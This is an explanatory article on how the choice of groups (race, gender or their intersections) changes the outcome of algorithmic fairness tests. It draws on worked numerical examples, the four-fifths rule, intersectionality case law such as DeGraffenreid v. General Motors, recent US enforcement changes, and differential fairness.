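# Race, gender or both: how the choice of groups changes which decisions count as fair

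## What a social partition is, and why a fairness test needs one

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that computer systems make, or help people make, are fair. Lenders use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict which defendants will reoffend, and hospitals to predict which patients will die. Many of the field's statistical tests measure group fairness. The tester sorts people into groups, computes an average for each group, such as the share who got the loan or the share the system misjudged, and checks whether the averages are close. The same tests work for decisions made without a computer, such as how a school district divides its budget.

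There are other ways to think about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers views on which an algorithm is unfair because it is inaccurate, or because its workings are obscure, with no comparison between groups at all. A group test needs something that those views can do without, namely a list of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the typical test in one line:

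$$|m(G) - m(\cdot)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } G$$

Here $m(G)$ is the average for group $G$, $m(\cdot)$ is the average for everybody, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Researchers have argued at length about what $m$ should measure, but the choice of groups in "for every group" matters as much. A tester who compares two races may reach a different result from one who compares two genders.

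### Partitions, refinements and crossing

The simplest kind of list, which mathematicians call a partition, puts every person in exactly one group. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) gives the standard definition of a partition of a population $N$: a collection $\pi = \{G_1, \dots, G_m\}$ of non-empty groups that do not overlap and that together contain everyone. A partition into social groups is a *social partition*, a term that Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) use in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*. They do not require the members of a group to share any attribute, and they allow categories that are socially constructed or have no inherent meaning.

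Whether a set of categories forms a partition depends on the population. In Stewart's example, "Black" and "white" may cover everyone in one town but leave out the Latino and Asian residents of the next. Whether the categories form a partition also depends on how the data were collected. Bynum and colleagues point out that a survey with a closed list of races can only show gaps between those races, and that a dataset that records gender as binary may contain no outcomes for people who identify in another way.

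A partition by one characteristic, such as race alone, is a *single-attribute partition*. According to *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), most work on group fairness uses the smallest such partition, with one attribute and two groups.

One partition is a *refinement* of another if each of its groups lies wholly inside a group of the other. A refinement splits groups without merging or reshuffling them. For example, dividing both women and men into those under 40 and those 40 or over refines the gender partition. The race partition does not refine the gender partition, because a racial group normally contains both men and women.

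The *crossed partition* of race and gender refines both. Its groups are the non-empty combinations of a race and a gender, each called an *intersectional group*. Two races and two genders, for example, give Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Stewart calls the crossed partition the coarsest common refinement, because any other partition that refines both race and gender splits at least one of these groups further. The same construction works for any number of attributes. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a way to measure whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across groups, assigns each person to one combination of categories from all the protected attributes.

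### Three conditions to check on a partition

Once the groups are chosen, the tester needs something to compare across them. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a person actually has the property in question (will repay the loan), let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the person receives the favourable decision, and let $S$ be a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that $Y = 1$. Three fairness conditions come up often.

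*Statistical parity* holds for a partition $\pi$ when

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G_j) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G_k) \quad \text{for all } G_j, G_k \in \pi$$

In words, each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate.

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, holds when

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G_j) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G_k) \quad \text{for } y \in \{0,1\} \text{ and all } G_j, G_k \in \pi$$

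In words, each group has the same false positive rate (the share of people without the property who get the favourable decision) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the property who get the unfavourable decision).

*Calibration* holds when

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=p, G_k) = p \quad \text{for all } G_k \in \pi \text{ and every score } p \text{ that occurs in } G_k$$

In words, among the members of a group who receive score $p$, a fraction $p$ have the property.

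All three formulas contain $\pi$. "This system satisfies equalized odds" is therefore an unfinished sentence until somebody adds the partition.

The three conditions can also conflict on a single partition. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed its scores for Broward County, Florida. Stewart recounts that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a high-risk score roughly twice as often as white defendants, which violates equalized odds. Other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both races. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed why both sides could be right. Calibration and a version of equalized odds for scores can both hold only if the groups have the property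 at the same rate or if prediction is perfect. The argument over COMPAS was about race, but Stewart adds that the same county's data showed a similar amount of bias in error rates against women compared with men.

Each condition also allows bad treatment within a group. Hardt and colleagues note that a lender can satisfy statistical parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem with calibration. If a lender scores every member of a group at the group's average repayment rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated for the group, but members who would almost certainly repay get scores that are too low. A finer partition can expose such treatment, because some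 of the people treated badly may then form their own group.

### When groups overlap

Some approaches drop the rule that each person belongs to exactly one group, sometimes because the data don't fit it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) measures false positive rates on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, by the religions that a comment mentions. A comment may mention several religions or none. The paper compares every combination of religions, so a comment that mentions both Christianity and Judaism counts under "Christian", under "Jewish" and under the pair.

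Hébert-Johnson and colleagues dropped the rule because they thought earlier work, which applied calibration to a few large and often disjoint groups, gave too coarse a guarantee. They instead specify a *subgroup class*, a possibly enormous collection of groups that may overlap in any way, and ask for approximate calibration on every group in the class at once. They call this requirement *multicalibration*. The class might contain, for example, every group defined by some combination of four recorded attributes.

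Overlapping groups differ less from a partition than they seem to. Stewart observes that one can always get a partition by making each overlap a separate group, for example: mentions Christianity only, Judaism only, both, or neither. The drawback is that the new groups are smaller and the large original groups are no longer on the list.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a population has four cells of 100 people each: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A planner cares about a success rate, such as the share of people who finish a training course, and can fund programme X, which helps Black men, programme Y, which helps Black women, or neither. The table gives each cell's success rate in per cent.

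| | Neither | Programme X | Programme Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Black women | 30 | 30 | 46 |
| White men | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| White women | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The planner wants the groups to be as equal as possible, and so needs a *disparity measure*, a number that sums up how far outcomes differ between the groups of a partition. This planner adds up the absolute gaps between group averages, counting each pair of groups once:

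$$D(\pi) = \sum_{j<k} |\mu_j - \mu_k|$$

where $\mu_k$ is the success rate in group $k$. Bynum and colleagues minimised a sum of this kind in their study of school funding in New York City. (Counting each pair twice would double every total and leave the ranking alone.)

Suppose the planner divides people by race. The cells are equal in size, so the rate for Black people is the plain average of the two Black cells, and likewise for white people. With neither programme, the gap is $|40 - 60| = 20$ points. With X, the Black average rises to 50 and the gap is $|50 - 60| = 10$. With Y, it rises to 48 and the gap is $|48 - 60| = 12$, so the planner funds X.

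Now suppose the planner divides the same 400 people by gender. With neither programme, men and women both average 50, so the gap is 0. Programme X raises the men's average to 60, which opens a gap of 10. Programme Y raises the women's average to 58, which opens a gap of 8, so the planner chooses neither programme.

Over the crossed partition there are four groups and so six pairs; in general, as Monnier and colleagues note, $n$ groups give $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

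| Gap between | Neither | Programme X | Programme Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men and Black women | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Black men and white men | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Black men and white women | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Black women and white men | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Black women and white women | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| White men and white women | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum | 120 | 140 | 72 |

The planner funds Y, and X is now worse than doing nothing. Programme X closes the 20-point gap between Black men and white women, but it widens the gap between Black men and Black women by 20 points and opens a 20-point gap between Black men and white men, where there had been none. So the same people, programmes and measure lead to three different decisions.

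Either programme would help 100 people and harm nobody, so one can fairly object that a planner who chooses neither is using a poor measure. The measure includes only gaps between groups, so a gain for a group that is level or ahead counts as a loss. Monnier and colleagues show more generally that the way an analyst combines the gaps can reverse a ranking. Here, if the planner looked only at the largest gap between crossed groups, X would tie with doing nothing at 40 points, though Y would still rank first with 24.

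Bynum and colleagues also suggest counting only how far each group falls below some minimum rate. With a minimum of 50%, doing nothing is no longer the single best option under any partition, but the choice between X and Y still depends on how the planner divides the population. By race, the shortfall is 10 points with neither programme, 0 with X and 2 with Y, so X is best. By gender, there is no shortfall under any option. Over the crossed groups, the shortfall is 20 points with neither, 20 with X and 4 with Y, so Y is best.

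The result of a simple pass-or-fail test also depends on how people are grouped. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as computing one disparity figure and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. If the rates in the first column were selection rates, they would pass by gender (50 against 50) and fail by race (40 against 60, a ratio of 67%).

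This happens because a large group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells, and many different cell rates give the same average. A Black average of 40% could mean 50% for men and 30% for women, or 40% for both. Knowing the gender averages as well does not determine the cell rates. Adding $t$ points to the rates for Black men and white women in the "neither" column, and subtracting $t$ points from those for Black women and white men, leaves every race and gender average unchanged. With $t = -10$, the rates for Black men, Black women, white men and white women become 40, 40, 60 and 60, so women and men of the same race do equally well. With $t = 30$, they become 80, 0, 20 and 100. Black women's success rate could be anything from 0 to 80% without changing any race or gender average.

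This kind of averaging happens in real data too. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluates a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. For Black patients as a whole, the model's sensitivity, the share of deaths it correctly predicted, was 0.805. Across the 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, sensitivity ranged from 0.333 to 1.000. Some of that spread is noise, because the most extreme figures come partly from very small groups (there were only 41 deaths among all 472 Black patients). But the paper also finds differences within groups that had more deaths.

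### Four views on which groups to compare

Some people would judge one attribute at a time. A US district court did this in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* when it told five Black women that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two. Others would compare groups defined by combinations of attributes, as Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) do in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, arguing that systems of power and oppression interlock. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) would test a very large class of overlapping subgroups, because a decision rule can look fair on a few listed groups and still treat some combination of them badly. Still others would not base fairness on any fixed set of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that any two people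 who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment.

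## The case for judging one attribute at a time

Anti-discrimination law mostly works by listing protected grounds. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. EU law on private discrimination lists racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, point out that the EU list is exhaustive, so nobody can bring a claim on a ground it omits. The simplest way to turn such a list into a fairness test is to take the grounds one at a time, comparing the races, then the sexes, and so on.

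### What a short list has going for it

Probably the best argument for judging one attribute at a time is that a legislature chooses the comparisons before anyone has seen the figures. In the worked example above, the planner funded programme X, programme Y or nothing, depending on the partition. An employer who wants to look fair, or a plaintiff who wants to find a gap, could therefore choose the result by choosing the partition afterwards. A fixed list of grounds prevents this. It also lets employers know which comparisons to check, rejected applicants understand those comparisons, and voters campaign to add a ground they think is missing.

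A short list also keeps down the number of groups. Suppose a statute lists five grounds and each has only two categories. Taken one at a time, the grounds give 10 groups. If pairs of grounds count too, there are 50 groups, and if combinations of any length count, there are $3^5 - 1 = 242$. (A group either fixes one of the two categories on a ground or leaves that ground open, which gives three options per ground; the subtracted one is the group that leaves everything open, which is everybody.)

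Judging one attribute at a time also means fewer, larger groups. Roy and colleagues note that subgroups shrink, and may end up empty, as one adds attributes. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) describes a lawsuit in which group size mattered. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all the women at the company, which left her with statistics on Black women alone. The appeals court observed that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought their share to the expected level, and it would not infer discrimination from so small a gap. Figures for all women would have given her much more evidence, since women held only 1.8% of supervisory posts in 1976 and 6.6% in 1979.

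A court can sometimes deal with a double disadvantage one ground at a time. Roy and colleagues give the example of a minimum height for security jobs, which excludes more women than men and more people of some nationalities than of others. A woman of one of the shorter nationalities faces both obstacles, but a court can identify each separately, so she can in principle get a remedy. The approach works less well for their other example, a ban on headscarves at work, which specifically affects Muslim women.

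Larger private employers in the US file a yearly workforce report, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The form asks for the number of workers in each job category by race and sex together. Defenders of judging one attribute at a time sometimes also argue that official statistics are reported that way, but this argument is weak for US employment.

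### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The best-known judicial defence of the single-attribute view came in a case about a car plant in St. Louis. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), General Motors employed only one Black woman there before 1970, as a janitor. Until May 1970 the company kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. It cited Missouri laws that limited women's working hours and barred them from working around moving machinery. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black.

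GM then hired 6 Black women for hourly production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it employed 155 Black women, just under 2% of a workforce of about 8,500. According to figures the court had, Black women made up nearly 22% of the population of metropolitan St. Louis.

When a recession came, GM's agreement with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. In January 1974 the workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs reached everyone hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman at the plant except the janitor.

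Emma DeGraffenreid, whom GM had hired in June 1973, and four other women sued the company and the union on behalf of Black women as a class. They argued that the layoff rule continued the effects of GM's earlier discrimination, because Black women had had almost no chance to build seniority. All five said they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 if GM had not discriminated. Being hired then would have put them ahead of the 1968 cutoff and protected them from the layoffs.

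In May 1976 the trial judge, Kenneth Wangelin, considered their sex and race claims separately. He dismissed the sex claim, partly because GM had followed Missouri law and partly because it had hired women before Title VII took effect. Crenshaw notes that those women were white. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted to join it to another race discrimination suit against GM. The judge in that suit refused, and Wangelin then dismissed the whole action.

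He would not allow a combined claim. Neither he nor the plaintiffs had found a decision that treated Black women as a specially protected class, and he thought that combining the two remedies would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. In a passage that Crenshaw quotes, he also warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

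The arithmetic above gives this worry some basis. It is a reason to limit how many attributes are combined, but Wangelin did not explain why the limit should be one. Group size was also not much of a problem in this case. The plant laid off about a quarter of its workers and all but one of its Black women, a difference large enough to see without a delicate statistical test. Crenshaw objected that Wangelin's approach protected Black women only where their experiences coincided with those of white women or Black men.

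Wangelin's appeal to what Congress intended is also open to doubt. Mayeri (2015), in *Intersectionality and Title VII*, describes a memorandum that the lawyer Pauli Murray circulated to members of Congress in April 1964, when "sex" was at risk of being removed from the bill. Murray argued that a Black woman would find it exceedingly difficult to tell whether an employer had rejected her for her race or her sex, so a law that covered only race would leave her exposed. Murray wanted the bill to cover both. A Black woman should then not have needed to know which was the reason, but Wangelin's court still required her to know.

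The Eighth Circuit revived only the race claim. Its judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to Wangelin's reasoning, but they upheld his dismissal of the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had just ruled that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before Title VII. So the women would probably have lost on seniority under Title VII even if Wangelin had accepted Black women as a group.

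### Combined claims since 1976

Other courts soon disagreed. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. It concluded from the "or" in Title VII's list that Congress meant to prohibit discrimination on any or all of the listed grounds. Wangelin had read the same list as alternatives. Listing the grounds separately therefore does not settle whether courts should compare groups on one ground at a time.

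The *Jefferies* court used a "sex-plus" analysis, which goes back to *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court held that an employer could not refuse to hire women with pre-school children while hiring men with such children. The employer had hired plenty of women, but it discriminated by sex plus a second characteristic. In *Jefferies*, the second characteristic was race. Mayeri calls the analysis awkward, and it does treat Black women as a subclass of women and race as an add-on. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington accepted the method but, fearing endless subdivision, allowed only one added characteristic, which corresponds to the 50-group option in the five-ground example.

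Some later courts went further in allowing claims that combine attributes. In *Hicks v. Gates Rubber* (1987), the Tenth Circuit let Black women combine evidence of racial and sexual harassment. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994) that two bases of discrimination "cannot be neatly reduced to distinct components". In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack Hotels* (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed older women to bring sex-plus-age claims under Title VII, although Title VII does not itself prohibit age discrimination.

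Mayeri reports that by the mid-1990s most courts no longer automatically rejected combined claims. But a 2011 study by Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues, which Mayeri cites, found that plaintiffs with intersectional claims were half as likely to win as other plaintiffs. Mayeri also cites Minna Kotkin's 2009 sample of summary judgment decisions, in which employers won on 96% of multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination claims in general. These figures compare different lawsuits, and weaker cases may account for some of the gap because a plaintiff with little evidence might well allege every ground that could apply.

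European judges have been more cautious. Roy and colleagues say the European Court of Justice has mostly evaded the issue, and they cite its *Parris* judgment as an example of its resistance to treating intersectional discrimination as a special type. Individual countries can go further, as Spain did in 2022 with a law that explicitly covers intersectional discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule, by race and by sex

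The four-fifths rule turns the single-attribute approach into a simple calculation. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, once by sex and once by race or ethnicity. A ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

A hypothetical employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and hires 50 Black men, 28 Black women, 40 white men and 50 white women.

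| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and white applicants | 39% | 45% | 87% |
| Women and men | 39% | 45% | 87% |
| Black women and the highest crossed groups | 28% | 50% | 56% |

The employer passes when its hiring is judged by race alone and by sex alone, even though it hires Black women at just over half the rate of Black men or white women.

In official questions and answers on the Guidelines, issued in 1979, the agencies told employers that they did not have to make crossed comparisons between subgroups such as Black women and white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, though they added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. This reasoning assumes that cases like the one in the table are rare.

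### US enforcement since April 2025

The four-fifths rule is used in disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that produce unequal results whether or not the employer intended them. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing these claims. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then ordered the closure of pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025) reports. On 4 June 2026 the commission adopted a new enforcement plan, which prioritises intentional discrimination instead, according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*.

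Five days later the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent, pressures them to discriminate by race to even out those outcomes. According to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*, the opinion covers the 1978 Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC has also set out to rescind the interpretive parts of those Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC stated that other agencies could keep interpreting and applying the Guidelines as before.

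Congress, however, had not changed Title VII. *What Changed in Federal Hiring Enforcement in 2026* (2026), an August summary, describes the three steps that remain in the statute. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Justice Department's lawyers want courts to make the second step much easier for employers by presuming that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. Their opinion is not a court ruling, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available.

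The retreat matters especially for hiring software, because a screening tool may disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) concludes that the order makes it difficult for the EEOC to investigate such cases.

The federal government may also lose a regular count of workers by race and sex together, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July 2026 to end the EEO-1 and five related reports. According to Seyfarth, the commissioners' 2–1 vote only opened the process, and the reports remain compulsory until the commission considers public comments and issues a final rule.

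The Justice Department's lawyers accept that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, and anyone who computes such statistics still has to choose which groups to compare.

### The argument from limits

Another argument for the short list doesn't depend on any country's law. Except in special cases, no imperfect system of prediction can be fair across every possible division of a population (the proof comes later), so if every combination counts, some group will always fare worse. Stewart concludes that we have to accept some lingering bias. A society must therefore decide which comparisons matter, and a public list of grounds is a reasonable way to record the decision.

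This argument seems right, but it would support any limited list equally well. It gives no reason to prefer judging race and sex separately over judging, say, the four groups formed by crossing them. A list's inclusion in a statute doesn't justify it either, since lists differ. The EU directives include age, disability and sexual orientation, which Title VII does not name. Facebook's advertising policy, which Stewart quotes, adds family status and medical or genetic conditions.

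A defender can answer that elected legislators wrote the statutory list, which gives it an authority that a researcher's list lacks. That is a good reason for a judge to follow it, but it is less useful for working out whether a decision was fair. The judges in *Jefferies* also thought they were following the list.

Stewart suggests some reasons that could support choosing a particular group: a history of discrimination against it, its present deprivation, and the specific decision and population involved. These reasons can change with circumstances. In an example he borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, people who wear size 8 shoes don't need protection as a group, but they might if size 8 shoes became extremely hard to find. By these standards, there was a strong case for comparing the Black women at the St. Louis plant as a separate group. GM had hired almost none of them before 1970,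 and in 1974 it laid off all but one.

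## The case for crossing race with gender

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* counted General Motors' hiring of white women against the Black women's sex discrimination claim. Crenshaw objected that an employer's good record with white women and Black men does not show that it treats Black women fairly. Most later arguments for crossing race with gender start from this problem, which Crenshaw called *intersectionality*.

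### Crenshaw's argument

According to Crenshaw, a Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, or both at once. She may also face discrimination specifically as a Black woman, which is not the sum of the other two. Crenshaw compares her to someone hurt at an intersection, where cars may have come from one direction or several and the skid marks may not show which driver was responsible. She likens a court that requires proof of either race discrimination or sex discrimination to someone who won't call an ambulance until the driver is identified.

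Courts also made the opposite mistake. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical plant for race discrimination and asked to represent all its Black employees. The court let them represent only Black women. It found extensive race discrimination at the plant but awarded back pay and seniority only to the Black women, because it thought their interests conflicted with those of Black men.

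Crenshaw admits that these complaints look inconsistent, since she objects both to courts treating Black women as no different from other women and to courts treating them as too different. She answers that a Black woman's claim may or may not differ from other women's, so a court should not decide in advance which it is. Her argument is therefore a reason to add Black women to the list of groups, but not to remove women or Black people from it. Crenshaw also doubted that adding a group to the existing framework would be enough.

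Crenshaw also argues that white men who bring "reverse discrimination" claims combine race and sex, just as the St. Louis women did. A white man cannot show race discrimination alone, because white women do not suffer it, or sex discrimination alone, because Black men do not. Yet she found no case in which a court rejected such a claim for combining the two grounds.

A count by race can hide the absence of Black women, as the workforce figures in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* show. Between 1976 and 1979, the Black share of workers in the company's top five labour grades rose from 3.3% to 8%, but all of those Black workers were men. These figures are shares of posts, so they do not measure how many Black women were qualified for promotion, which the court said Moore had failed to establish.

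### Disadvantages that add, compound or intersect

The invented hiring rates below illustrate "more than the sum of its parts." The four groups have the same number of applicants. The last two columns give ratios of the kind that the four-fifths rule uses. The ratio by sex equals the ratio by race in every row.

| Disadvantage | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Black rate ÷ white rate | Black women ÷ white men |
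| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 82% | 67% |
| Compounded | 60% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 68% | 42% |
| Purely intersectional | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 83% | 67% |

In the additive case, being Black costs 10 points and being a woman costs 10 points, so Black women lose 20. In the compounded case, each attribute is a disadvantage alone, but Black women lose 35 points, 15 more than the sum. In the purely intersectional case, neither Black men nor white women lose anything, and Black women lose 20 points. One can measure the departure from the sum with an interaction term, where $r$ is a group's hiring rate:

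$$I = r_{\text{Black women}} - r_{\text{Black men}} - r_{\text{white women}} + r_{\text{white men}}$$

It is 0 in the additive case, −15 in the compounded case and −20 in the purely intersectional case. For the hypothetical employer in the previous section, who hired 50 Black men, 28 Black women, 40 white men and 50 white women out of 100 applicants from each group, it is −32.

In the additive row, selection rates pass the four-fifths rule by race and by sex but fail it for Black women. The case for crossing race with gender therefore does not depend on Crenshaw's claim that the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. Two modest disadvantages that only add together can put the group with both below the four-fifths threshold, even when the comparisons by race alone and by sex alone stay above it.

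Whether Black women's disadvantage exceeds the sum of the race and gender disadvantages also depends on the scale. Suppose an employer's first interview cuts Black applicants' chances by a sixth, and its second cuts women's chances by a sixth. If 60% of white men pass both, so do 50% of Black men, 50% of white women and 41.7% of Black women. In percentage points, Black women trail white men by 18.3, slightly less than the 20 obtained by adding the two separate gaps. In ratios, their disadvantage is exactly the two penalties multiplied together. Roy and colleagues call discrimination that occurs over several incidents or stages *sequential*, and note that the law usually assesses each incident as a separate case.

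It is hard to say how common each pattern is. Roy and colleagues cite a 2015 Eurobarometer survey in which about a quarter of the discrimination people reported was on more than one ground, but such reports cannot show whether the effects added or compounded.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) compared two legal tests for discrimination on data from 21,790 US law school applicants. The applicants were real, but the researchers wrote the admissions rule, a cutoff on a weighted sum of college grades and test scores. For each non-white woman, they used a causal model to estimate what her grades and score would have been if she had belonged to the comparison group. They checked whether the rule rejected the 15 applicants most like her more often than the 15 most like her hypothetical counterpart. They found 8 cases of discrimination when they required a woman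 to show it by race and by sex separately, and 130 when they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute.

This is good evidence that a law requiring separate proof of discrimination on each ground will miss people, but weaker evidence that non-white women face a disadvantage greater than those of race and sex added together. The 130 cases were 7.1% of non-white women, and the test for race alone had flagged 7.3% of all non-white applicants. Most of the cases the crossed test found could therefore reflect a racial disadvantage that non-white men also faced. The separate tests found so few cases mainly because few women could also show discrimination by sex.

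### Laws that recognise combined grounds

Section 14 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 provides for a combined claim, but it has never taken effect. The Act's explanatory notes give an example close to Crenshaw's. An employer who thinks Black women are bad at customer service passes one over for a reception job. The employer can answer a race claim by pointing to a Black man in a similar role, and a sex claim by pointing to a white woman. Section 14 would let her bring one claim on both grounds together. It covers only two characteristics at a time and only direct discrimination, so it would not help someone whom a neutral test screens out. Ministers announced in 2011 that they would not bring the section into force, and in April 2025 a Labour government that favoured reviving it was still collecting evidence.

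California went further with SB 1137, signed in September 2024. Since 1 January 2025, the state's main civil rights, employment and education statutes have covered any combination of protected characteristics, however many. The legislature said it was affirming the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Lam*, so the law probably changed less for employees in California than it would have in a state whose courts had ruled the other way.

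The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, which covers only pay, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another ground that EU equality law protects, such as ethnic origin or age. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the Netherlands had already said it would be about six months late. Under the directive, employers need not collect data on grounds other than sex. A Black woman can therefore allege that her employer underpays Black women, but the pay gap report that her employer must publish will compare only women and men.

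These three laws settle who may bring a claim. They do not say how large a difference between crossed groups is too large.

### Differential fairness

The best-known way to put a number on it is *differential fairness*, which Foulds and colleagues modelled partly on the four-fifths rule. Let $\pi$ be a crossed partition. A decision rule is $\varepsilon$-differentially fair if

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid G_j)}{\Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid G_k)} \le e^{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for } y \in \{0,1\} \text{ and all } G_j, G_k \in \pi$$

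For any two intersectional groups, the ratio of one group's rate of a decision to the other's must lie between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, all the rates are equal. If $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, one group may be up to three times as likely as another to get the job. The four-fifths rule corresponds to $\varepsilon = -\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$. The form of the definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing individuals. It keeps a version of that standard's guarantee, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, learning that someone got a loan reveals little about that person's race or gender.

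The hypothetical employer again serves as an example.

| Partition | Lowest hiring rate | Highest hiring rate | Smallest ε that holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 39% | 45% | 0.143 |
| Gender | 39% | 45% | 0.143 |
| Race and gender crossed | 28% | 50% | 0.580 |

(The ratios of rejection rates are closer to 1 than the ratios of hiring rates, so the hiring rates determine $\varepsilon$.) As before, the employer breaks the four-fifths limit, which is $\varepsilon = 0.223$, only when the groups combine race and gender.

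Foulds and colleagues proved that a bound on the crossed groups also holds for the coarser groups. A coarse group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its crossed groups, so it lies between the lowest and highest crossed rates. The ratio between two coarse groups' rates therefore cannot exceed the largest ratio between crossed groups' rates. An employer who gets the crossed value down to 0.223 knows that the values by race and by gender are also at most 0.223. This meets Crenshaw's demand that the law protect Black women without ceasing to protect women. It also means that a tester with five two-category attributes has to compare only the 32 fully crossed groups, instead of all 242 groups defined by one or more of the attributes. The table shows that a bound on the coarser groups does not guarantee the same bound on the crossed groups.

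The guarantee holds even when the figures for a single attribute are misleading. In an admissions example from the same paper, gender A has a higher admission rate than gender B within each race (93% against 87%, and 73% against 69%), yet gender B has the higher rate overall because more of its applicants belong to the race with the higher admission rates. In this example, $\varepsilon$ is 1.511 over the crossed groups, 0.867 by race and 0.233 by gender.

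The $\varepsilon$ of 1.511 comes from the rejection rates. The university rejects 31% of its least successful group and 7% of its most successful, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio of admission rates is only 1.35, which alone would give $\varepsilon = 0.303$. When most people get the favourable decision, counting rejections makes the same process look far less fair. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) uses only the favourable decision, so two auditors reporting "differential fairness" may publish different numbers for the same data.

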